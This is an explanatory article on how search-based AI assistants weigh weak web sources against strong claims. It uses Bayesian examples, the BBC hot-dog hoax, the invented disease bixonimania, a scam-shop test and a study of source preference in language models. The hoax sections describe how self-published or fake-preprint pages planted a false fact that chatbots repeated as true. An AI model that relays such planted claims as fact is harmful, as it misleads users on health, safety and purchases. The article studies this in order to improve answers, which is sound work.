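# Weak sources and strong claims in AI-generated answers: judging the evidence and wording the answer to fit

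## What makes a source adequate for a strong claim

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer many factual questions by searching the web and writing a short text with links to the pages they found. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) uses the term "answer engine" for such a system, which takes a question in ordinary language and returns a single written response that cites web pages for its claims. One search can return a government register, a clinical trial, a company's advertisement and an unsigned blog post, and the answer often sounds equally confident whichever of them it relies on. People who build or use these systems therefore need a way to judge whether the sources behind a claim are good enough to support it, and to decide how the wording of the answer should change when they are not.

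Suppose a parent asks an assistant whether the maker of a child's car seat has recalled it. The assistant finds the seat in the national safety regulator's recall register and answers: "Yes. The manufacturer recalled this seat in March because the harness can come loose in a crash." The next day another parent asks the same question. This time the search misses the register and finds an undated, anonymous page that says the same thing. The assistant gives the same answer, with a small link at the end. Unless the second parent opens the link, the answer looks as well supported as the first. The register entry gives the first parent good reason to stop using the seat. With only the anonymous page as evidence, the second parent has good reason to ring the manufacturer and ask.

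A strong claim is a factual statement that is surprising, consequential if wrong, or unqualified. The recall sentence is all three. Whether a source is adequate for such a claim depends on several properties that are easy to confuse.

Provenance is the chain that leads from a claim back to whoever first observed, measured or invented it. The register entry is based on a notice from the manufacturer, which is based on a test or a complaint. The anonymous page may be based on the same notice, a misreading of it, or nothing. Source quality is how far a reader can rely on a source for a particular kind of claim. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought it unhelpful to treat a witness's credibility as an average over everything the witness testifies to. A parents' forum, for example, may be excellent on whether the seat fits in a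 small car but useless on recalls. Support means only that the cited page contains what the answer attributes to it. Independence is the degree to which two sources reached a claim without copying each other or a common origin.

An answer can fail on any one of these while passing the rest. If the assistant cites the regulator's register but the entry covers last year's model, the source is excellent but doesn't support the claim. If the assistant repeats the anonymous page word for word, the page fully supports the answer but is a poor source. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) predicts that this second problem will last, because better models fabricate fewer references but still depend on the trustworthiness of the pages they draw on. A post by a father whose own harness came loose has the shortest possible provenance, since he was there,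 but it can't establish that the manufacturer recalled the model. Five parenting sites with the same story don't corroborate it if they all took it from his post. A claim can also pass every test and still be false, for example if a clerk at the regulator typed the wrong model number.

### How a search-based answer is produced

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model answers from documents fetched for the question as well as from what it learned in training. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes the usual sequence. The system rewrites the user's question into search queries, a web-search service fetches candidate pages, a program called a reranker sorts them, and the language model writes a cited answer from the passages that remain.

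Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, observed these steps in ChatGPT by recording the data its servers stream during a response. They put 80 questions to the GPT-5.5 Instant setting, 20 times each. An average run issued 1.45 queries, returned about 23 main candidate pages and cited 6.5. None of the 1,600 runs searched for the user's question in the user's exact words. The slower GPT-5.4 Thinking setting, on a smaller set of 30 questions, issued nearly 12 queries and returned about 74 candidates, yet cited fewer than 8. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports a test in which a smaller OpenAI model answered 651 questions repeatedly, and all 22,315 addresses it cited came from its own searches. If the searches do not return the recall register, careful writing will not add it to the citations.

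Whether an adequate source is among the candidate pages is partly luck. In the GPT-5.5 Instant runs, 44.5% of the candidate pages for a typical question appeared in only one of the 20 repetitions, so two people asking the same question can easily get different evidence.

Information about the source is lost at several points, the first of which is ranking. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes standard RAG systems as ranking documents only by how close their meaning is to the query, which gives an official record no advantage over a fabrication. A chatty page that repeats the parent's question in its headline may well outrank a register full of model codes. Practice evidently varies, since *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* lists credibility alongside relevance among the things a reranker scores.

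More information is lost when the search results reach the model. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the company's documentation for developers who connect Claude to the web, lists what each result contains: the address, the title, the date of the last update and the content. No field gives the author, the kind of publisher or where the page got its facts, so the model has to infer these from the text, which it can often do. The citation returned with the answer contains even less. It has an address, a title and at most 150 characters of the cited passage, which is enough room for the claim but seldom for its caveats.

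Source selection favours features that have little to do with reliability. Jiang and colleagues found that 16.9% of the snippets ChatGPT cited had 500 characters or more, compared with 1.9% of those it did not cite. They treat length as a signal rather than a cause, since it may reflect the type of page or its position in the results.

An AI-generated answer can drop doubts that its source expressed. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. A sixth model judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain. Its verdicts matched the consensus of 129 human annotators more closely than the average annotator's did. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrased scientific findings differed in certainty from the original, and most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times more likely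 to raise the certainty than to lower it. In one case, a radiologist had listed a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese medical videos also tended to drop conversational hedges, the words and phrases that lower the stated confidence of a claim.

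Finally, the cited source may not be where the sentence came from. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) cautions against treating citations as evidence of origin, because a model can answer from what it absorbed in training and then attach a plausible citation. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) adds that when the retrieved document was also in the training data, an outside observer can't tell whether the model answered from memory or from the document. In that case, even a citation that supports the claim can mislead the reader about where the answer came from.

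### Why a surprising claim needs better evidence

The idea that stranger claims need stronger evidence dates back at least to David Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748). Hume argued that people trust testimony only because experience has shown them that reports generally match the facts. Experience also teaches them to doubt witnesses who contradict each other, are few in number or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. When a witness reports something that people have seldom or never observed, the experience that supports trusting the witness conflicts with the experience that makes the event unlikely, and each weakens the other. Hume therefore concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous.

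The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the thought its popular form in 1979, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", a few years after the sceptic Marcello Truzzi had used nearly the same words. Critics of the slogan complain that it leaves "extraordinary" undefined. Probability theory can supply the definition, through Bayes' rule, which in its odds form reads:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

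The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a source would report a claim with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.05 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.05, or 18. If the claim was as likely true as false beforehand, the report raises the odds from 1:1 to 18:1, a probability of about 95%. If the claim had one chance in a thousand of being true, the report raises the odds from 1:999 to 18:999, a probability of about 1.8%. The source is equally reliable in both cases. But of 100,000 claims of the unlikely kind, 100 are true and the source reports 90 of them, while 99,900 are false and the source reports 4,995 of them, so about 98% of its reports of such claims are false.

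| Probability before any report | After one report | After a second, independent report | After a copy of the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | over 99% | 95% |
| 1 in 20 | 49% | 94% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 24% | 1.8% |

The last two columns show how much independence matters. An independent second report from an equally good source multiplies the odds by 18 again, which raises the probability of the one-in-a-thousand claim to about 24%, while a copy leaves the odds unchanged. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proved this for a guru and a blind follower. A second report changes the odds only if, given the first, it is more or less likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A blind follower agrees with the guru either way, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same. A website that repeats only 40% of what another publishes also adds nothing if it repeats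 truths and falsehoods at the same rate.

Most real pages fall somewhere between a copy and an independent witness. If the second source copies the first without checking half the time, and otherwise investigates independently with the same 0.9 and 0.05 probabilities, its report has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 instead of 18. The probability of the one-in-a-thousand claim then rises only from 1.8% to 3.2%. Goldman describes two ways a second source can add more support. It can bypass the first source, as a separate eyewitness or experiment does, or it can test the first source's reasons thoroughly enough that it would have caught a mistake.

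The mathematician Charles Babbage argued against Hume in 1837 that enough independent witnesses who tell the truth more often than not will outweigh any improbability. In the example, a third independent report raises the claim's probability to 85% and a fourth to 99%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Arif Ahmed doubts that even witnesses who never colluded are independent in the required sense. He concedes that partly dependent witnesses can still add up, as long as the value of each additional one doesn't shrink toward nothing too fast. This decline is the main concern with web pages, because anyone can copy them in seconds.

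Even an improbable claim can be believed without elaborate proof if it rests on a report that would hardly have appeared had the claim been false. Suppose a newspaper prints the winning number of a lottery with a million tickets. Beforehand, that number had one chance in a million of winning, yet readers rightly believe a single report of it. If the paper misprints one result in a hundred, and a misprint is equally likely to be any of the other 999,999 numbers, the chance of its printing this particular number when another one won is about one in a hundred million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 100 million to one, and by Bayes' rule the reader should be about 99% confident that the printed number won.

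This test is more exact than asking whether a source is generally accurate, and self-interested sources do badly on it. A man who wants people to think he won a prize will make that particular false claim rather than any of a million others. Similarly, someone who plants an invented fact online to see whether chatbots will repeat it has chosen that falsehood in advance. In such cases, the probability that the source would make the claim even if it were false can be close to 1. The report is then almost worthless as evidence, however clear and detailed the page is.

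An assistant has to estimate figures like the 0.9 and the 0.05 itself, much like the layperson in Goldman's paper who must choose between two experts without being able to check their reasoning. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence such a person can use: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and the expert's past record. He thinks the record may be the best of these, though interests are often easier to discover. To show how much interests can matter, he cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit bodies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may reflect which drugs companies choose to test. Even so, a company-funded report that finds nothing wrong with a drug is weak evidence,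 because nearly all company-funded reports find nothing wrong.

Hume also gives an example of how the rule can lead someone to reject a true claim. An Indian prince who had never seen frost refused to believe the first accounts of what cold does to water. Hume says, correctly, that the prince reasoned justly, even though he was wrong about frost. A low prior probability protects against fabricated claims but also delays the acceptance of real discoveries. Because independent evidence can overcome a low prior, the remedy is to gather more of it rather than lower the standard.

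### Improbability and the cost of a mistake

Even an unsurprising claim can deserve caution if an error would cause serious harm. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, compared two hypotheses from industrial quality control: that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. Anyone would demand more confidence before accepting the first, because an error about the drug could kill people.

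How probable a claim must be before it is worth asserting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If asserting a falsehood does nineteen times as much harm as withholding a truth, asserting is the better choice only above a probability of 19/20, or 95%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. To reach 95%, a claim that started at even odds needs a likelihood ratio of 19, so the source in the worked example falls just short. A claim that started at one in a thousand needs a ratio of nearly 19,000. To provide that alone, a source that reports 90% of truths would have to report such a claim in fewer than one in 21,000 cases where it is false.

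The stakes don't change the probability that a claim is true. If a medicine's stated maximum dose is 95% likely to be correct, it remains so even though a mistake could be fatal. The high stakes are a reason to check a second reference before printing the number, but describing the number as doubtful would misreport the evidence. Nobody suffers if a blog's story that a village once elected a goat as mayor is false. But if the story is only 1.8% likely to be true after one report, an assistant that states it as fact is almost certainly telling the user something untrue.

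One reply to Rudner in the philosophy of science is that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and let the people who act on it decide whether it is high enough. This partly applies to assistants too, because the user usually has more information about the stakes than the software has. But an assistant that states a claim without qualification, such as "the manufacturer recalled this seat", has already accepted it, and so has decided for the user that the evidence is sufficient.

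Leaving a claim out can also do harm. A false report of a car seat recall would mean a phone call and perhaps a few days' inconvenience for a parent, while failing to mention a real recall could lead to a child's death. So the single anonymous page may be too weak to justify stating the recall as fact but too important to leave out, and the assistant needs a way to mention the recall without asserting that it happened.

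### Possible responses to weak sourcing

*CITECHOICE* (2026), an experiment on how search assistants choose what to cite, used instructions that resemble those of a commercial product. Two of them give the main options for handling weak evidence. The model should search again with better queries if the results are insufficient, and answer with calibrated caveats if the sources are relevant but imperfect. More specifically, an assistant with weak evidence for a strong claim can do five things, alone or together.

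The AI can search further, which is the only response that improves the evidence, provided it looks for an independent source. Another blog with the same sentence adds nothing, but searching the regulator's register by model number helps a great deal, even if the recall isn't listed. Suppose the anonymous page raised the probability of a recall from 50% to 95%, and the register lists 98% of real recalls. If a careful search finds no entry, the probability falls to a little over a quarter.

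An AI-generated answer can attribute the claim by naming the source and its kind in the sentence, as in "According to an unsigned, undated web page, the manufacturer recalled this seat in March." A link at the end of the sentence does not show what kind of source it is, because a link to a blog looks like a link to a register. Attribution leaves readers to judge the evidence themselves, so it helps only those who know how reliable such a page is.

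An AI-generated answer can include a hedge, such as "The manufacturer may have recalled this seat." A hedge lowers the stated confidence but doesn't give the reason for the doubt, which might be one poor source, two good sources in conflict, or a forecast that nobody could make with certainty. Its usefulness also depends on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements turn out to be true. Developers try to improve calibration through instructions and training. If "may" covers everything from 2% to 90%, a worried parent learns very little from it.

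The assistant can flag the recall separately, explain that it found the recall on a single page but could not find it in the official register, and suggest asking the manufacturer. Flagging suits claims that are uncertain but could have serious consequences if ignored, because it gives the user a way to check them.

Or it can abstain, which means declining to answer because the evidence does not settle the question. Abstaining is right in the goat case and probably wrong in the car seat case, unless the response includes a warning. Saying "I could not find reliable evidence of a recall" reports a failed search, but "there is no recall" is a strong claim that needs as good a source as the claim that there is one.

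## Two invented facts that chatbots repeated

Hoaxes are useful for studying how chatbots treat weak sources because the person who invented the fact can explain exactly what is false and where it first appeared. Reporters have closely followed two hoaxes, one by a BBC journalist who awarded himself a sporting title and one by a medical researcher in Sweden who made up a disease.

### The hot-dog champion

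Early in 2026 Lily Ray, a specialist in getting web pages to rank highly in search results, told the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain that people were changing what AI tools tell the public just by publishing articles on their own websites. Germain tried it in February. He wrote a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal site, which gets little traffic, and ranked himself first. He based the ranking on a recent South Dakota contest that never took place and filled the lower places with invented reporters and real ones who had let him use their names, as he recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that the winning score was 7.5 hot dogs and that the whole job took about 20 minutes.

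Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search pages) were confidently repeating the claim, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), a summary of Germain's BBC article. Both Google products reproduced his text almost word for word. Germain points out that an ordinary search result would have sent people to his website, where they could see that he had named himself champion and suspect bias. He says AI tools only sometimes show a link, and few people open it.

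Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. Newser credits it with not falling for the trick, but Gizmodo says it may just have been slower to pick up the page. If Claude's search missed the page, we can't tell from its good answer how it would handle the next hoax. Germain's test was informal, and one day's answers can't establish which explanation is right.

The claim reached the other answers so quickly that the systems almost certainly found the page by searching when someone asked, since developers do not retrain a chatbot overnight. Gizmodo instead blames AI companies for scraping the web indiscriminately and feeding the results into their models. It also notes that Google's figures show essentially no public interest in the topic, so a single page with the right title had no competition and was easy to find.

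A system given that page could have detected several problems. No other page covered the subject, although a real international contest would normally be mentioned elsewhere, such as in a local newspaper or a post by one of the losers. Germain had published the page himself, so no editor had checked it. It also ranked him first, which gave him a reason to write it whether or not it was true.

The lack of any mention elsewhere is probably the best clue that the contest was invented. If nine in ten real contests of this kind are mentioned somewhere besides the winner's own site, and invented ones never are, then a thorough search that finds no other mention divides the odds that the contest was real by ten. The winner's page had barely raised those odds, because it was so self-interested. A statement that the contest was not a joke would not help, since a hoaxer can write one as easily as an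 honest reporter.

These signs don't prove a page false. A village running club, for example, publishes its own race results, wants its members to look good, and is often the only source on who won. An assistant that refused to use such pages would miss many true and harmless facts. It can use them and tell the reader that the result comes from the club's own website, which adds only a few words and does no harm if the result is right.

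Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo later asked Google which technology journalists could eat the most hot dogs, the AI Overview replied that no prominent ones were known for it. After more prompting, it mentioned a "recent study" in which fabricated blog posts had fooled AI systems, but did not name Germain or link to his page or the BBC. ChatGPT first produced a hypothetical ranking of four famous technology reporters. When asked for real information, it attributed the story to a single misleading or humorous source and linked to Germain's page and several follow-ups. ChatGPT's final answer is the better correction because readers can check it through those links. Google's answer made a reporter's prank seem more credible by calling it a study.

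Neither correction is good evidence that the systems had become better at judging self-published pages. By then the BBC had published Germain's account of the hoax, so anyone searching for the champion could also find the debunking. Germain had also planted a page about the best traffic police at hula-hooping. When the Scientific American host searched for that topic during the interview, after the BBC article had come out, Google's AI Overview praised two officers Germain had made up, Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland and Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami.

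Companies use the same method for profit. Gizmodo lists some of Germain's examples. A brand of cannabis gummies got AI tools to falsely say its products had no side effects, and AI recommendations for Turkish hair-transplant clinics and gold retirement accounts came straight from press releases. Germain also cites a study of searches for the best product in a category. In roughly 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first.

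### A disease with made-up patients

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, was teaching medical and psychology students how language models are built. She invented a disease, bixonimania, so that she could trace it from a stray mention on the web to a chatbot's answer. Its symptoms were sore eyes and pinkish eyelids, and its supposed cause was blue light from screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that the disease had to look credible both to software and to a person who didn't look closely. She gave it an invented researcher at an invented university because she expected models to give more weight to people at credible institutions than to companies. The name was a clue that the disease was fake, since doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions.

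Her team posted about bixonimania on the blogging site Medium in March 2024. Two preprints, which are papers put online before other experts have reviewed them, followed on 26 April and 6 May. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser".

The May 2024 preprint *Bixonimania*, by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, is written as a randomised controlled trial. According to its abstract, four weeks of blue light for twelve hours a day significantly increased the pigmentation around participants' eyes. The methods section describes the participants as "fifty made-up individuals", and the funding section credits the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". At least one of the two papers also contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether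 A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an investigation by Chris Stokel-Walker for Nature.

A specialist could tell that the paper was fake without the jokes. The abstract gives the wavelength of the blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which runs from green to red. It also mentions patients with "Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z". Dermatologists use the Fitzpatrick scale to classify how skin reacts to sunlight, and its six types are numbered I to VI. In the results, participants exposed to the light rated the pinkness of their eyelids at an average of 7 out of 10 beforehand. Their average then rose by 3, so every one of them must have given the maximum score afterwards.

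The reference list adds some invented support. Three of the nine references have bixonimania in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team had published the word anywhere. The preprint also describes the disease as new and very rare, which could explain to a reader why textbooks don't mention it. Yet the evaluators supposedly used image-analysis software trained on a database of bixonimania cases, and a caption identifies one patient as having stage 4 of the disease. Doctors are unlikely to have built a database or defined four stages for a condition they had barely seen.

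Chatbots were describing bixonimania as real by April 2024. Smithsonian magazine, citing Nature, quotes Microsoft's Copilot calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and reports that Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the disease. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

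The trial did not appear until May, so the April answers relied on blog posts and, at most, a preprint a few days old. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around training data, in particular Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers use to build language models. Later models may well have learned the word that way. But training a model takes months, so the earliest answers probably came from live searches, as in the hot-dog case. She had expected the blog posts to have a negligible effect and some filter to keep the preprints out, and was surprised when chatbots picked up both.

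When Osmanovic Thunström described the symptoms, including sore eyes, the chatbot first suggested common explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. Most patients would presumably have stopped asking once it suggested allergies, but someone who has already ruled out the common explanations is especially likely to believe a rare one.

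The scientific format may have helped. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* quotes a researcher named Omar, who told Nature that models make more errors when a text looks professional and reads as if a doctor wrote it. Where the clues appeared also mattered. A system can answer "What is bixonimania?" from the first sentence of the abstract alone, which is a neat definition. The made-up participants come later, and Sideshow Bob is near the end.

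### Corroboration by citation

On 27 November 2024, Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal owned by the large scientific publisher Springer Nature, published a paper that presented the invented disease as real. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 people with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in northern India. In the discussion, the three dermatologists wrote that bixonimania was "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and that research on the mechanism was under way. Their only source for this was the May preprint.

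Anyone who searched for bixonimania could now find a hospital study with 250 real patients. One of its results looked relevant, because patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. But the dermatologists had only repeated somebody else's claim about bixonimania, in one sentence of a study about something else. They had not diagnosed anyone with it or tested the effect of blue light.

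Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an assistant gives a newly named disease a 5% chance of being real, and judges a preprint about it five times as likely to exist if the disease is real as if it isn't. The preprint raises the probability to about 21%. If the assistant mistakes the journal article for independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 18, the probability rises to 83%. But the dermatologists evidently had not read far enough to reach the made-up participants, and would have written the same sentence whether or not the disease existed. So the article's true likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability should have stayed at 21%.

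Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made language models more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it by name. This is plausible, but it is her impression rather than a measurement. The citation can't explain why chatbots first treated bixonimania as real, since they had been describing it for seven months before the article came out.

Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), attributes the retraction to three irrelevant references, one to a fictitious disease, and states that the editors no longer had confidence in the work's accuracy or provenance. The authors disagreed with the decision. Nature published its investigation on 7 April. Three days later, the preprint server replaced the trial, which had been online for 23 months, with a notice headed *Withdrawn* that describes the content as fabricated.

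The journal's retraction notice doesn't contain the word "bixonimania", so a system that searches for the word could find the article and miss its retraction. To avoid this, the system would have to check whether each paper has been retracted before citing it.

Germain's hoax gained similar false support. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, read about his success and published a page that ranked her first in a later contest, but Google or ChatGPT (Germain could not remember which) still named him as the reigning champion. His main explanation is that other pages had by then repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which repeated it to say that it was false. If he is right, the system was responding to how often the claim appeared rather than to what the pages said about it. Notopoulos's failure alone can't confirm this, because her page may have failed for other reasons.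 Experiments on how models choose between conflicting sources test the effect of repetition better.

The two hoaxes have different weaknesses, so a simple rule that catches one can easily miss the other.

| Rule for the assistant | Hot-dog page | Bixonimania trial |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer research papers to personal websites | Catches it | Misses it, because it looks like a research paper |
| Require more than one page | Catches it until other people write about it | Misses it, because the team posted several items |
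| Read the whole document before relying on it | Misses it if the author keeps a straight face | Catches it in the methods section |
| Look for a record that does not depend on the author | Catches it | Catches it, unless the assistant accepts "new and very rare" as an excuse |

Only the last rule works reasonably well on both. It also takes the most work, since it requires at least one more search and some idea of where a real contest or disease would be recorded. A randomised trial, for example, should normally have an entry in a public trial registry, and the bixonimania preprint gives no registration number. Like Hume's prince, an assistant that follows the rule will also reject some true reports, since the first honest account of a new disease has no independent record behind it either. Scoring sources by how far they agree can't replace the rule, because sources that copy a claim from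 one another agree perfectly.

### How the answers should have read

In the days after Germain published his page, an assistant asked for the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists could have written:

> I found no independent record of hot-dog contests among technology journalists. The only ranking I found is on the reporter Thomas Germain's own website, where he puts himself first. I found no other source for the South Dakota contest he mentions.

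This answer gives the user everything the search found, along with the reason to doubt it. Writing that Germain "may be" the best would have been worse, because it suggests that he is a serious contender with close rivals. Declining to answer would also have been acceptable, since nobody is harmed by not knowing, but the attributed version is more useful to someone who has seen the claim and wants to know where it came from.

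For bixonimania, the right answer depends on the question. Someone who asked what it was in May 2024 should have read something like this:

> I found no evidence that doctors recognise bixonimania as a disease. The word appears in a few blog posts and two papers that have not been peer reviewed, one of which describes its participants as made up. If your eyes are sore or your eyelids have changed colour, a doctor can check for common causes such as allergies and infections.

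After the Cureus article came out, the assistant should have added only that a journal article also mentioned the disease and cited one of the same two papers. The assistant should not have worded its answer any more confidently.

The assistant should not have mentioned bixonimania to someone who described sore eyes without naming the disease. Unlike a possible car seat recall, the claim contains no urgent warning. Even a user who believed the trial would have concluded only that blue light can tint the eyelids pink. The user loses nothing if the assistant leaves that out, but might delay treatment for a real infection if the assistant includes it.

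Since April 2026, the evidence has justified a much firmer answer: "Bixonimania is not a real disease. Researchers in Sweden invented it in 2024 to test AI systems." An assistant that still wrote "bixonimania may not be a recognised condition" would understate what anyone can now check and leave a worried reader in needless doubt.

### How often shopping answers carry a warning

Neither hoax shows how often chatbots warn people about a bad source in everyday use. A test of shopping questions gives a partial answer. In September 2026, Podqi, an American company that protects brands against counterfeiting, and Gauge, which analyses AI search, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands. The Verge reported the results in November. The questions included which websites are best for buying a brand and whether the brand ships abroad (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t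 Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*).

The companies collected 6,795 answers, 2,265 from each chatbot, according to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026). About 9% of the answers included a website that the researchers considered risky: 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% presented it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% included a warning.

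ChatGPT warned in 24% of its answers that showed a risky site, far more often than Gemini or Perplexity. Based on the published percentages, ChatGPT gave about 180 such answers and warned in about 43 of them, while all three chatbots together gave about 610 and warned in about 55. Gemini and Perplexity therefore warned in roughly a dozen of their 430 or so answers with a risky site, or around 3%. This figure is approximate because the published percentages are rounded, but the gap is too large for rounding to explain.

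Podqi has a commercial interest in these results because it sells protection against the problem it was measuring. It also helped decide what counted as risky. ID.nl's *Slecht winkeladvies door ChatGPT en Gemini* points out that 367 of the 718 risky web addresses were merely inactive. Recommending a closed shop is still a mistake, and someone could later register its address and use it for fraud, but until then the address can't take anyone's money. Including these addresses may also have lowered the warning rate, since a chatbot may not treat a closed shop as suspicious.

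The totals also depend on the choice of questions, which Podqi wrote itself instead of collecting from real shoppers. Questions about regional websites and international delivery produced a risky site 16% of the time, more than any other type, so a test with fewer of them would have had a lower overall rate. Questions about large brands produced risky sites about half as often as questions about small ones. The 9% is therefore a poor estimate of the danger to an average shopper. The low rate of warnings is more informative because it measures what the chatbots did once a doubtful site was in the answer.

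Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT et Gemini peuvent vous diriger vers de faux sites marchands* includes responses from both companies. OpenAI said it was still improving its safeguards against misleading sites in shopping results. Google's spokesperson said that Gemini can make mistakes and that it shows links to its sources so users can check them. In a shopping answer, though, the link itself is often the danger, because a shopper who follows it to check the source arrives at a fake shop designed to look genuine.

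Tom's Guide also misreports one of the results. It describes the 24% as ChatGPT's share of all the warnings, but it is the share of ChatGPT's risky answers that carried a warning. By the estimate above, ChatGPT produced roughly three-quarters of all the warnings. An assistant asked about the test could find both the correct and incorrect versions on news sites of similar standing. Counting the outlets that print each version would be a poor way to choose between them, because they all take their figures from the same test.

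## How language models choose between sources that disagree

Germain suspected that a chatbot kept naming him as hot-dog champion because so many pages had repeated his claim. Public chatbots are poor tools for testing this, because outsiders can't control which pages a search returns or find out what the model learned in training. Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing the facts and sources and putting them directly into the model's prompt.

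In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how a source's publisher affects which source a language model chooses when sources disagree. They used 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) had already studied which evidence sways language models, but they looked at a text's relevance and style rather than its publisher.

### Invented facts from invented sources

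Schuster and colleagues started with 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other things, and changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. In one pair, two tables describe Sarah Kim, a small business owner, and differ only in her date of birth, which is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other. The model has to pick a date. Its training data can't supply the answer, because Kim doesn't exist, and both dates are equally plausible.

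Each table can carry the name of a source, which may be a government agency (such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights), a newspaper, a private individual, or a social media account (such as @GrantedMortal7505). The sources are all fictional, so a model can't have learned that a particular newspaper is partisan or careless. Its choices reflect only what it learned about newspapers in general.

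Many models favour a table because of its position, whatever it contains. The researchers therefore showed every pair in both orders, with and without named sources, and measured the difference:

source preference = probability of an answer with named sources − probability of the same answer without them

Suppose a model tends to pick the first table. The registry gives the 1986 date and a social media account gives the 1987 one.

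| Position of the registry's table | Probability of 1986, no sources | Probability of 1986, named sources | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 72% | +12 points |
| Second | 40% | 58% | +18 points |

The average change is +15 points, so the model favors the registry. The tendency to pick the first table affects both probabilities, so subtracting one from the other largely removes its effect.

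### Government first, strangers last

All 13 models preferred information with a named source of any type to information labelled "No source available". Eleven of them preferred both kinds of institution (government and newspapers) to both kinds of individual (private individuals and social media accounts). The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. The models also tended to prefer newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

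This ranking is sensible for a date of birth, which a registry records and a stranger usually has to guess, but it would be wrong for other questions. A father whose child's harness came loose knows more about it than a reporter who read his post. Schuster and colleagues make a similar point with a 1951 experiment, in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The preference for popular accounts is harder to defend, because a large following doesn't show that an account is accurate.

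The researchers also asked the models which of two sources was more credible, without showing them any conflicting facts. They compared the stated preference with the model's behaviour in 195 cases, one for each combination of 13 models and 15 contrasts between sources. The stated preference was in the same direction but significantly stronger in 139 cases, and in the opposite direction in 38. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B rated older people as more credible but favoured claims from younger people when the facts conflicted. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's own ratings of outlets to predict which pages it will follow.

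Without named sources, nothing in the prompt could settle Kim's date of birth, so the right response was to abstain. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it less than 4% probability, and only Qwen2.5-32B gave it more than half. When the sources were named, abstention became more likely in eight models and less likely in only three, although the names should have given the models less reason to abstain, at least when a registry disagreed with an anonymous account.

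### The effect of repetition

Schuster and colleagues tested whether repetition could overturn the ranking. They paired a government agency's claim with a conflicting claim from social media accounts, and gave the social media claim extra support in three ways.

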